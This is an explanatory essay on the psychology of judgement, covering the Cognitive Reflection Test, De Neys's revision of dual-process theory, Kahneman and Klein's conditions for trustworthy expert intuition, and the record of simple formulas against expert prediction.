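The correct answers are five minutes and 47 days, not the 100 minutes and 24 days that come to mind. Each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so 100 machines make 100 widgets in the same five minutes. The patch doubles every day, so it covers half the lake on day 47, one day before it covers all of it.

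Of the 3,428 people who took the test, most of them American university students, a third answered no questions correctly and 17% answered all three correctly. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did best, but only 48% of them got full marks, compared with 5% at the University of Toledo.

Frederick had several reasons to think that the wrong answer usually comes first, even to people who end up right. Some people had crossed out 10 cents and written 5 cents next to it, but nobody had done the reverse. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the puzzle, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the trap. People also did far better on a puzzle with the same algebra and no obvious wrong answer, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more. (The bagel costs 12 cents.)

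Scores on the test also correlated with other choices. When asked to choose between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month, 60% of those with full marks said they would wait, compared with 35% of those who scored zero. The test soon became a standard measure of how readily people question a first answer, and researchers have since given it to people who could consult an AI assistant.

### Reflection or arithmetic

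People can also get these puzzles wrong because they are bad at arithmetic. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, pointed out that it was unclear how much of the link between test scores and good decisions came from reflection and how much from skill with numbers.

In *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* (2011), Maggie Toplak, West and Stanovich reported that the test predicted how people did on problems like Kahneman and Tversky's, even after they controlled for intelligence and other mental abilities. They favoured reflection as the explanation, and thought the test picks up a reluctance to make mental effort that intelligence tests miss. But intelligence isn't the same as skill with numbers, so some of the extra predictive power could still come from arithmetic.

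Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel (2020) disagreed, finding that the three puzzles measured the same ability as ordinary maths questions that have no tempting wrong answer. This is evidence against the idea that the puzzles mainly test people's ability to resist a tempting answer, but it doesn't explain the result for the banana and bagel problem.

Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) gave 1,706 people in the United States three tests: Frederick's test, a numeracy test, and a set of trick questions that need no calculation. One trick question asks what place you are in after you overtake the runner in second place, and the tempting but wrong answer is first. Each score helped predict how well people did on 12 classic problems, including the Linda problem, even after the researchers controlled for the other two scores. So reflection and numeracy both seem to matter, and a low score on Frederick's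 test doesn't show which of them a person lacks.

### Answering without time to think

In the main part of their experiment, Lawson and colleagues told one group to give the first answer that came to mind, told another to reflect deeply before answering, and let a control group work at its own pace. If people needed deliberation to get these problems right, the fast group should have done very badly. It got 52% right, compared with 59% for the control group and 62% for the reflective group.

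Wim De Neys, a psychologist in Paris, has led much of the research challenging the classic explanation. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), he cited the gap between 62% and 52% as evidence against it. In his view, a drop of ten percentage points is too small if right answers depend on deliberation, so many people must be finding them by intuition.

Deliberation probably contributes more than the ten points. Nobody enforced the instruction to answer at once, so some of the fast group may have thought for a few seconds, and others presumably guessed some answers correctly.

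For anyone giving advice, the more useful comparison is with the control group, who worked at their own pace. Rushing people lowered their scores by about 7 points, while urging them to reflect raised scores by less than 3. That gain was no longer statistically reliable after the researchers adjusted for what people already knew. Knowledge made a much bigger difference. A day or more before the main problems, everyone answered two easy questions on each rule, such as whether a car is more likely to be green or to be green with Bluetooth speakers. In the control group, people who missed both easy questions got 27% of the matching hard problems right, compared with 69% for those who answered both correctly.

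Paying people for correct answers has a similarly limited effect. Enke and colleagues offered people in Nairobi about a month's pay for correct answers. The participants took much longer to respond, and their success on the Cognitive Reflection Test rose from about 35% to 48%, but they did hardly any better on most of the other problems. Extra effort seems to help when people already have the knowledge to solve a problem.

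### Right the first time

In 2011 Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced a more direct test of whether people correct their intuitions. Participants answer a problem immediately, then see it again and take as long as they like to give a final answer. If the classic explanation is correct, most people whose final answer is right should have answered wrongly at first.

It is difficult to make sure that the first answer is intuitive. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) reports four experiments with 419 people. In two of them, people had three seconds to give the first answer, about as long as others had needed just to read the problem and click. Two experiments had people remember a pattern of dots while they answered, which took up working memory that deliberation needs. One of these experiments used both the time limit and the dots.

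Some of the problems set a stereotype against a base rate. For example, a group contains 995 accountants and 5 clowns, and one member is funny. Is that person an accountant or a clown? Other problems set belief against logic, as in the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, as you can see by replacing roses with cats.

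| First answer, then final answer | Base-rate problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The most common outcome was a wrong first answer that stayed wrong after deliberation, as the classic explanation predicts. But when the final answer was right, the first answer had also been right 74.8% of the time on the base-rate problems and 87.6% of the time on the logic problems. Deliberation corrected some wrong answers but also changed some right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of about 7 points on the base-rate problems and 2 on the logic problems. Adding the deadline and the dots did not make correct first answers less common.

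With only two options, people will sometimes be right by luck. Bago and De Neys replied that random guessing would also have led to poor performance on control problems, where the stereotype and the base rate pointed the same way, yet over 90% of first answers to those problems were right. Guessing therefore can't fully explain the correct quick answers, but they may still involve less logic than they seem to. Someone can choose the accountants because 995 is a big number, without weighing it against the description. One of the commentaries published with De Neys's 2023 article called such logical intuitions illusory.

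The bat-and-ball puzzle is a harder case because people have to produce a number. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, reported seven studies of the puzzle and again concluded that people often reach the right answer intuitively. A pilot by Lawson and colleagues suggests otherwise. Of 88 people who answered the puzzle twice, 8 were right the first time and 28 the second, so at least 20 were right only on the second attempt. Frederick's crossed-out answers also fit that result. It remains unclear how often people correct themselves on this puzzle.

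Still, the general pattern has turned up in other tasks. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* extends it to the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. *The smart intuitor*, by Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys, found that greater mental capacity correlated more strongly with getting reasoning problems right straight away (0.44) than with correcting a wrong first answer (0.22).

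### Noticing that something is wrong

People who give a wrong answer may still sense a problem with it. To test this, researchers compare a problem that has a tempting wrong answer with a nearly identical one that doesn't. De Neys gave the example of two trays of marbles, where drawing a red one wins a prize. The small tray has 1 red marble out of 10, and the large tray has 9 out of 100. Many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles, although it gives a 9% chance of winning and the small tray gives 10%. In the control version, the large tray has 11 red marbles out of 100, so the tray with more red marbles also gives the better chance.

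People who choose the large tray in both versions give the same response, so any difference in their behaviour should come from the conflict in the first version. In most such studies, people who answer wrongly take longer and feel less confident when there is a conflict, even when they have little opportunity to deliberate. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) found that people who answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle were less confident than they were on an easy version. Some of these people seem to feel doubt and answer anyway, so Kahneman's conclusion that they simply don't check is incomplete.

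Other experimenters have failed to find this doubt. Travers, Rolison and Feeney (2016) tracked people's mouse movements during the Cognitive Reflection Test. People who chose the right answer tended to move towards the wrong one first, but those who chose the wrong answer showed no such movement towards the right one. Mata and colleagues (2017) tracked people's eye movements and found that those who answered wrongly paid less attention to the conflicting information. The studies that do find doubt mostly report averages, which could come from only a minority noticing the conflict.

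### When people check and still get it wrong

Meyer and Frederick (2023), in *The formation and revision of intuitions*, reported 59 new studies with 72,310 participants. Most of the studies were about the bat-and-ball puzzle. The researchers tried various ways to make people reflect, but people often still gave the wrong answer, 10 cents. Many kept it even when they were shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it. The results showed that Frederick had been too optimistic in 2005, when he wrote that anyone who thought about 10 cents for even a moment would see the mistake, and that catching it was practically the same as solving the puzzle.

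Andrew Meyer told his employer, CUHK Business School, that first conclusions can be "very sticky", even when people have hardly thought about them. This problem differs from a failure to check. Someone who never looks at an answer again may only need a reminder, but a reminder won't help someone who looks at the contradiction and still believes the answer. Meyer and Frederick suggested that intuition can corrupt deliberation. If so, the familiar account in which System 2 corrects the errors of System 1 is wrong for many of the people who make this mistake.

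### The switch paradox

People occasionally deliberate because someone else prompts them, as when a colleague points out an error. They also have to deliberate when an unfamiliar problem brings no answer to mind. It is harder to explain why someone would deliberate when they already have a plausible answer and nobody questions it.

A traditional explanation is that System 2 monitors System 1 and intervenes when their answers conflict. De Neys argued that this is circular, because System 2 has no answer to compare until it has deliberated. In the bat-and-ball problem, a person can notice that 10 cents conflicts with 5 cents only after calculating 5 cents, which is the deliberation that the conflict was supposed to trigger.

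De Neys argued that Kahneman's idea that System 2 is always running at low effort doesn't solve this problem. If low effort is enough to find the right answer, the answer didn't need demanding deliberation. If it isn't enough, the low-effort check has no other answer to compare with the intuition. This objection is slightly overstated, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. In the bat-and-ball problem, a person can reject the intuitive answer of 10 cents by seeing that $1.00 is only 90 cents more, without knowing that the ball costs 5 cents. But the person still needs some reason to do that subtraction.

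Adding a third system to compare the other two doesn't resolve the paradox, because it too would have to wait for System 2's answer. Running both systems in parallel all the time doesn't resolve it either. This would waste effort, and people would still have to wait for the slow answer or act before they knew whether it agreed with the fast one. Some people clearly switch to System 2 by themselves, so a theorist can't plausibly avoid the paradox by claiming that nobody does.

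### De Neys's model

De Neys's solution is that System 1 can produce both answers. An adult has practised fractions for years at school, so the trays may bring to mind "choose the small one" as well as "choose the large one". Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends mostly on how well practice has tied it to that kind of problem. Call the strengths I1 and I2. The person's uncertainty is

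U = 1 − |I1 − I2|,

where the vertical bars mean the size of the difference, whichever number is larger. The closer the two strengths are, the more uncertain the person is. Deliberation starts when U rises above the **deliberation threshold**, *d*, and stops when U falls back below it. System 1 can make this comparison without effort, so nobody has to deliberate in order to decide whether to deliberate.

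Suppose that *d* is 0.6. A person then deliberates whenever the two strengths are less than 0.4 apart.

| | I1 | I2 | U | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One intuition is much stronger | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | The person gives the first answer without checking |
| The intuitions are close | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | The person starts to deliberate |
| Deliberation suppresses the first | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | The person stops and gives the second answer |

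If only one intuition comes to mind, U is 1 minus its strength, so the person accepts a strong intuition without deliberating. If no intuition comes to mind, U is 1 and the person has to deliberate.

Suppose the intuition with strength 0.9 is wrong. With no rival, U would be 0.1. A weak correct intuition of 0.3 raises U to 0.4, which the person might feel as slight doubt, but this is still below the threshold. This would explain how people can be slower and less confident when they give a wrong answer, yet not correct it. The formula doesn't take into account which intuition is right, so a strong wrong intuition goes unchecked in the same way as a strong correct one.

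The confidence ratings that Bago and De Neys collected fit this account. People were very confident when they stuck to their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. When they changed it, in either direction, they had been less confident in their first answer and took longer to give the final one.

These results came before the model, so they aren't an independent test of it. Nobody can observe the strengths of the intuitions directly, and a researcher who inferred them from people's answers could fit almost any result. Gigerenzer made the same complaint about "representativeness". It is better to measure the strengths separately. Šrol and De Neys gave people neutral versions of problems, without a tempting wrong answer, and performance on these was the best single predictor of who solved the versions that had one. The formula is also very simple, since it gives a tie between two weak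 intuitions the same uncertainty as a tie between two strong ones. De Neys offered it as one possible version of a working model.

### Thinking hard in defence of a mistake

In *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* (2025), De Neys lists four functions that deliberation can serve: response control, response generation, response justification and regulation. Control includes holding back a tempting answer, as in the last row of the table. Generation means working out a new answer step by step, as most people must do for 17 × 24. Justification means searching for reasons to support an answer one already has, and regulation means steering one's own thinking.

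Only some deliberation is checking. A person may concentrate hard and for a long time on justifying an answer without testing whether it is true, as people did when they defended wrong answers to Wason and Evans's card puzzle.

The model shows how such effort can entrench a mistake. With a wrong intuition at 0.8 and a right one at 0.6, U is again 0.8 and the person deliberates. If they look for reasons to believe their first answer and find some that sound good, the wrong intuition might rise to 0.95 and the right one fall to 0.45. U is now 0.5, so they stop thinking and give the wrong answer, with more confidence than they had before. If they had found no good reasons, the wrong intuition might have dropped to 0.7, raising U to 0.9, and they would have kept thinking.

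These numbers are only an illustration. The two-response experiments show that people often keep a wrong answer when given time to reconsider, but not how many of them used that time to defend it. Some probably just clicked the same option again. Meyer and Frederick's results are better evidence that people can scrutinise a wrong answer and still keep it, because many of their participants could see information that contradicted it.

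### One kind of thinking or two

De Neys revised the two-system theory, but other critics think there are not two systems. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul (2009) argued that two-system theories are too vague and that the evidence for them is inadequate. David Melnikoff and John Bargh (2018) objected that the supposed features of each system don't consistently occur together. A fluent typist, for example, types on purpose but with little effort or awareness of each finger, so typing is "slow" thinking by one criterion and "fast" by others.

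Arie Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) proposed a single account in which intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules. Someone guessing which of two cities is larger could apply the same rule, take-the-best, either deliberately or so automatically that the answer just comes to mind.

Evans and Stanovich replied that such critics were attacking a whole class of theories rather than any particular one. Their own narrower definition, based mainly on working memory, is a good answer to Melnikoff and Bargh, since a theory that doesn't require the features to occur together isn't contradicted when they occur separately. It also partly answers Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, because identical answers don't show that two people used the same process. For example, a child may work out 6 × 7 by repeated addition while an adult remembers it.

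The reply is weaker against the view that thinking varies by degrees. A task can take up a little working memory or a lot, and nobody has found a natural point at which intuition ends and deliberation begins. De Neys admitted that dual-process theory doesn't specify one, either in seconds or in mental load. So if someone answers well under pressure, a defender of the classic explanation can always say that the pressure was too light to stop them deliberating. Some commentaries on his article defended a version of the distinction, while another called it a useful heuristic that doesn't describe behaviour accurately.

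De Neys considered this dispute separate from his own argument. Single-process theorists also accept that some judgements take more time and effort than others, so they too must explain when people make the extra effort. The experiments can't easily settle whether the difference is one of kind or degree, because both sides expect time pressure and memory loads to impair judgement to some extent.

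The practical conclusions mostly don't depend on the answer. Rushing people makes their judgements worse. Telling them to slow down helps only a little. People who don't know the relevant rule need to learn it, and learning it can also improve their first answers. An organisation that wants a second look at important judgements shouldn't rely on people to ask for one when they feel unsure, because they may feel no doubt about their worst mistakes. It also shouldn't treat a long, well-argued explanation as proof that someone tested their judgement, since they may have spent the time defending it.

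The advice to "use System 2" is harder to defend, even if there are two systems. It doesn't distinguish between someone who never checked, someone who lacked the knowledge to check, and someone who checked and still believed the wrong answer. A reminder might help the first person, but the second needs teaching, and the third may need someone else to decide.

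## When expert intuition can be trusted

Experts use intuition too. A fire officer may order a crew out of a building without being able to say why, and an investor may have an equally strong feeling about a share. The officer's feeling deserves far more trust than the investor's, but neither can tell from the feeling itself how far to trust it.

Kahneman spent much of his career studying intuitions that fail, while Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies professionals at work, spent much of his studying intuitions that succeed. They worked together for several years to identify their disagreements and were surprised to find few. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, their 2009 paper, sets out when intuition is likely to succeed and when it is likely to fail.

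### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein started from a definition by Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who had studied chess players. A situation provides a cue, the cue brings back information from the expert's memory, and that information provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. A nurse can see that a baby is gravely ill in the same way that anyone can see that a friend looks tired, without being able to list the cues.

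Much of the evidence came from chess. Larrick and Feiler recount in *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015) that masters who thought aloud about their next move considered a few very good ones, while novices considered more moves and worse ones. In 1973 William Chase and Simon asked players to recall a board after a brief look. Masters recalled more than novices when the position came from a real game, but not when the pieces were placed at random. Their advantage therefore came from a store of familiar patterns, which Chase and Simon put at 50,000 to 100,000, rather than from better general memory.

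### The fireground commanders

In the mid-1980s Klein set out to learn how people make life-and-death decisions in seconds. Klein (2011) recalled in *Insight* that the officer in his first practice interview had been in command for 12 years and could not remember making a single decision. The officer said he just followed procedures, but when Klein asked to see them, he said nobody had written them down.

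For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have done something else. At 127 of these, the officer had recognised the situation as a familiar type and gone straight to the usual response. Officers compared options in fewer than 12% of cases, although the researchers had expected them to weigh up at least two. They made 78% of the decisions in under a minute.

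From this they built the recognition-primed decision model:

1. The commander recognises the type of situation. This brings to mind what to watch, what should happen next, what to aim for and an obvious thing to do.
2. The commander imagines doing it in this particular place.
3. If it works in imagination, the commander does it. If there is a flaw, the commander amends the plan or, if that is too hard, goes to the next most obvious action and imagines that.

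In Klein's model, a commander takes the first plan that will work, without looking for the best one. Coming up with the plan is System 1 and imagining how it would play out is System 2, so even Klein's experts don't rely on intuition alone.

One commander had to rescue a woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and landed on the supports of a road sign, where she lay face down and barely conscious. He considered the standard harness, which fastens from the front, but judged that turning her over would endanger her and his crew, and that fastening it from behind would strain her back. He rejected a second kind of strap for the same reasons. Then he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder and which buckles from behind. He pictured the rescue, saw no problem and ordered it, less than a minute after arriving. But ladder belts are made to fit over a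 firefighter's thick coat, and the woman was slender, so she slipped through. A crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have used a plain rope.

In another incident, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was getting very hot and oddly quiet. He did not know what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit an ordinary house fire. If so, part of his skill was being able to tell that the situation was unfamiliar.

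These interviews show how commanders decide, but not how often they are right. The researchers weren't studying correctness, though they did come across errors. They relied on officers' memories, some more than five years old, and sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves because the officer had never thought of any. An officer who made a lucky guess might tell much the same story as one who had read the signs.

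### The nurses

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) studied nurses in intensive care units for newborns who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. The researchers questioned them in detail about particular cases and identified a set of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and Crandall and a colleague turned them into a training programme for new staff.

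This is better evidence than the officers' stories, because other people could examine the cues. But it has a similar gap, since nurses remember the babies they saved more easily than their false alarms. A follow-up study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995), compared 14 highly experienced nurses with 5 less experienced ones. The 14 counted as experts partly because of their reputation, since their managers had nominated them.

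A later study, *Impact of parental and healthcare professional concern on the diagnosis*, compared clinicians' concern with outcomes in children with suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. After adjustment for other factors, the odds that a child developed sepsis within 48 hours were 68% higher if a nurse was concerned and 78% higher if a doctor was. The clinicians' intuition was therefore informative about sepsis, but only modestly. It did not reliably predict whether a child had a bacterial infection, although parents' concern did.

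The cues behind expert intuition are often ordinary. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a review of research on general wards, lists 37 signs behind nurses' worry, such as changes in breathing or behaviour. In seven of the studies it covers, the worry came before the patient's vital signs got worse. According to *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children*, a Belgian study of 3,980 sick children found that parents' worry was the factor most strongly associated with a clinician's gut feeling.

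### Two conditions for skill

If intuition is recognition, experts need something to recognise and a chance to learn it. Kahneman and Klein expressed this as two conditions. The first is a **high-validity environment**, where identifiable cues have stable relationships with later events or with the results of possible actions. The second is long practice with rapid and unambiguous feedback. When both are met, people with enough talent will eventually become skilled.

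A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. A good bet at poker often loses, but a player who keeps making good bets will do better in the long run, so there is a skill to learn.

| Task | Cues | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting house fires | Smoke colour, heat, the feel of a roof | Within minutes |
| Forecasting tomorrow's rain | Air pressure, wind, weather elsewhere | Within a day |
| Picking shares | Little that the price doesn't already reflect | Frequent, but mostly luck |
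| Forecasting politics years ahead | Few, and they may not last | Late, sparse and ambiguous |

Weather forecasters meet both conditions. Larrick and Feiler note that when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur is called **calibration**. In most studies, however, people who say they are 90% sure are right about 70% of the time.

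Predicting share prices fails the first condition because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. An analyst can still be good at judging what a company is worth, since that task has plenty of cues, such as earnings and competition. But this skill doesn't help predict the next change in price.

On politics, Kahneman and Klein relied on Philip Tetlock's long study, in which experts forecast distant events no better than newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein thought such forecasting was impossible. They pointed out that the 20th century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how it would have differed.

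### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Some feedback is worse than none. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment "kind" if feedback is clear and prompt, and "wicked" if it is likely to mislead. His best example comes from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells Thomas's story of an early-20th-century doctor in New York who was famous for spotting typhoid in its first stages. The doctor felt each patient's tongue for signs of the disease before making his prediction. His predictions always came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

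The doctor had long practice and clear feedback, and his predictions came true. But he had no way to see what would have happened if he had left the patients alone.

Most wicked environments are less dramatic. A manager sees how the people she hired turn out, but not how the people she rejected would have done, so she can't tell whether the signs of talent she relies on work. A shopkeeper who sells out of coats never learns how many more he could have sold. Suppose he stocks 100 each winter, and customers want 80 in half of all winters and 120 in the other half. He sells 80 or 100, an average of 90, when demand averages 100. Larrick and Feiler report that people in this position underestimate demand even when they have training and a financial reason to be accurate. A person who reviews an AI system's decisions may lack feedback in the same way as the manager if nobody follows up the cases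 that went through.

### Experts in some things

In 1992 James Shanteau sorted professions by whether researchers had found real expertise in them.

| Good performance | Poor performance | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

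Most of the people in the middle column have to predict what other people will do. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) used this to explain why psychologists disagreed about experts. Psychologists who studied decisions had mostly looked at fields such as clinical psychology, those who studied thinking had mostly looked at fields such as physics, and each group had generalised from its own sample.

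Shanteau also thought that experts do better when what they judge stays still. That can't be essential, since fires and weather change constantly.

Professionals can be skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein called this fractionated expertise, and considered it the rule in most professions. Auditors are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. *Diagnosing Expertise*, an economic analysis of caesarean births, separates a doctor's skill at performing the operation from their judgement about who needs it.

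Klein was thinking of experts who do their usual job in an unfamiliar situation. His fire study includes a blaze at an oil pumping station that took a week to contain. The local officers had little relevant experience and eventually called in consultants. Kahneman was thinking of people who use real knowledge for a purpose it doesn't suit, such as an analyst who understands a company and so feels able to predict its share price. Kahneman's cases seem more dangerous, because an oil fire looks different from a house fire, while a question about a familiar company's share price feels like the questions the analyst is good at.

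### The illusion of validity

In the 1950s Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and an interview. After each assessment he felt strongly that he knew the candidate and how they would do in training and in combat. Statistics from the officer school later showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt just as sure about the next candidate, and he named this the illusion of validity.

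The assessors did get feedback on their average record, but each new candidate still seemed easy to judge. Kahneman later explained that confidence comes mainly from how well the evidence fits together. If a candidate takes charge in the field test and speaks firmly in the interview, the two observations fit, so the assessor feels confident even if neither observation predicts anything.

Agreement between pieces of evidence can even be a bad sign. Suppose two tests each have a correlation of *r* with later performance and a correlation of *c* with each other. The best prediction from both together then has a correlation with performance of

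*r* × √(2 / (1 + *c*)).

If two tests each correlate 0.3 with the outcome (*r* = 0.3) and are unrelated to each other (*c* = 0), their combined correlation with the outcome is 0.42. If they nearly duplicate each other (*c* = 0.9), it is only 0.31, hardly better than one test alone. But the near-duplicates will agree about almost every candidate, so the assessor will feel more confident using them even though they predict the outcome less well.

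Experts can be good at noticing that a situation is odd, as the officer in the burning house was, without being able to tell which of their intuitions come from skill. Kahneman and Klein found no inner signal that separates a recognised pattern from a shortcut like judging by resemblance. Weather forecasters' confidence is informative because years of daily results have trained it. An expert without such feedback may be confident only because they have a plausible explanation.

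### Where Kahneman and Klein still differed

Kahneman and Klein agreed about the extremes, but much professional work lies in between. In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein accepted that acquisitions and other strategic decisions don't take place in high-validity environments, but thought these decisions had enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman distrusted intuition about any problem that was unique or nearly so.

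The conditions they agree on support Kahneman's view here. An executive may make only a handful of acquisitions, see the results years later, and never learn what would have happened otherwise. Klein, though, said that people should never act on a gut feeling alone, but should treat it as one piece of evidence and deliberately check it.

Kahneman and Klein also disagreed about when to use intuition. Kahneman wanted people to postpone it until they had collected the information, because an early guess, such as one about a company's price, anchors later estimates. Klein worried that methods for preventing errors also prevent insights.

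Klein and Kahneman disagreed most clearly about checklists. Klein liked them for repetitive work such as preparing a plane for take-off, but not for ambiguous situations. A checklist sets out what to do if a condition holds, and he thought people need expertise to judge whether it holds. Kahneman thought people needed checklists most in ambiguous situations, to keep them from overconfidence.

Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2004) asked doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Reading a list of the visible features before seeing the photograph made trainees more accurate but family doctors and dermatologists less accurate, presumably because it interfered with a routine that already led the experienced doctors to the right features. This supports Klein's view where experts have real skill, but it doesn't address Kahneman's point about situations where nobody has much skill.

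### Practice that keeps teaching

Research on training has made the second condition more precise. People stop improving when their work no longer challenges them, so years of experience alone are not enough. Larrick and Feiler give the example of someone who spends 10,000 hours playing tennis against beginners. The familiar 10,000-hour figure is only a rough average among people who reached the top, and some chess players have become grandmasters in about 3,000 hours.

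People also don't have to get all the feedback themselves. Medical students begin with what others learned from thousands of earlier patients, and pilots practise rare emergencies in simulators. A doctor may recognise a disease the first time they see it because somebody else worked out the signs, as the new nurses did after Crandall's training programme. Kahneman and Klein's wording understates this because it refers to the individual's own chance to learn.

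Experts do not always have a larger advantage over novices when a task is more orderly. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* tests the idea that their advantage is largest on moderately structured problems, because novices can also handle very orderly problems and chaotic ones are too hard for everyone. On a moderately unstructured problem, the experts used fewer but more informative cues than the novices, and their judgements were more accurate and agreed more with one another.

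### Can anyone know in advance?

The first condition risks being circular. If we call nursing a high-validity environment because nurses show skill, and politics a low-validity one because forecasters don't, then validity can't explain the difference in skill. Kahneman and Klein came close to this with politics. They admitted that the result of Tetlock's study wasn't obvious when he began, and they inferred from the experts' consistent failure that the problem lay in the environment.

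Lasting skill, beyond what luck would produce, proves that there were valid cues, but failure doesn't prove that there were none, because the experts may have had poor feedback or looked in the wrong place. Before anyone interviewed the nurses, a search of the medical literature would have missed some of the signs they were using.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring predictability separately. They record the cues available in past cases and calculate how well the best statistical combination of those cues predicts the outcome. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) applies this kind of analysis to forecasts of temperature and precipitation. The predictability of the task predicted the forecasters' accuracy very well, and accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters. The method needs good records, and it gives only a lower limit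 on predictability because it can't count cues that nobody recorded.

Validity can sometimes be established beforehand, from records or from an argument like the one about share prices, but in a new field it often can't. Feedback is easier to check. An employer can ask how many similar cases an expert has judged, how soon the results came back, and whether they came back for every case or only for some. Without good feedback, the expert's confidence is weak evidence of accuracy, even in an orderly environment. If the feedback was good, the employer probably has the records to score the expert's past judgements, which is a more direct test than checking either condition.

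## Inconsistency among experts and the advantage of simple formulas

Psychologists were scoring experts' past judgements decades before Kahneman and Klein worked together, usually by comparing them with a formula's predictions. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 of these comparisons in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In each one, professionals and a formula predicted the same outcome, such as whether a prisoner would break parole or how well a student would do at college. The formula was at least as accurate as the professionals in almost every comparison.

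Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguished clinical from mechanical prediction by how each combines information. In clinical prediction, a person considers the evidence informally, perhaps with colleagues, while mechanical prediction uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation. The term "clinical" covers parole boards and admissions committees as well as doctors. Both methods can use the same evidence, and a formula can include human impressions such as an interviewer's rating.

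In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies. Formulas did better in 63, clinicians did better in 8, and there was no clear difference in the other 65. Clinicians therefore did about as well as the formulas, or better, in just over half of the studies, which is a better record than many summaries of this research suggest. But a tie is still a reason to use the formula, because it costs less than an expert's time. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had no obvious subject in common. Grove and Meehl attributed those results to chance and to clinicians sometimes having more information than the formula.

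### Why crude formulas do well

The formulas in Meehl's review mostly used weights fitted to past cases. In 1979, Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that the weights hardly need fitting.

In one example, Dawes tried to predict the ratings that faculty had given 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon a few years after admission. He used three facts known when the students applied: their score on a standard entrance test, their undergraduate grades, and how selective their college had been. A regression formula had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings on cases it had not been fitted to. Adding the three facts with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48, while the admissions committee's own assessments had a correlation of 0.19.

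The committee's figure is uncertain because it comes from only 23 students. The committee had also admitted all of them, and leaving out the applicants it rated lowest tends to reduce its correlation. The success of equal weights is easier to trust because there is a mathematical reason for it. If two unrelated cues have correlations of 0.4 and 0.2 with the outcome, the best possible weights give a combined correlation of √(0.4² + 0.2²), or 0.45. Equal weights give (0.4 + 0.2)/√2, or 0.42. The wrong weights reduce accuracy very little as long as each has the right sign. But fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the data, as they did when take-the-best outperformed regression on new cases. Dawes thought a regression needed 15 or 20 cases per cue to be worth using.

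Dawes also tried a formula for marital happiness that subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. Only two of the 30 couples who called themselves happy argued more often than they had sex, compared with all 12 unhappy couples.

Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information to use but bad at combining it. He compared an applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with another who has 680 and 3.7. Most people would agree that good grades can make up for a lower test score, but few know how many points of one are worth a point of the other. Suppose the standard deviation among applicants is 70 for the test and 0.25 for grades. The first applicant is 1 standard deviation ahead on the test and the second is 1.6 ahead on grades, so a formula that gives equal weight to these standardized differences picks the second.

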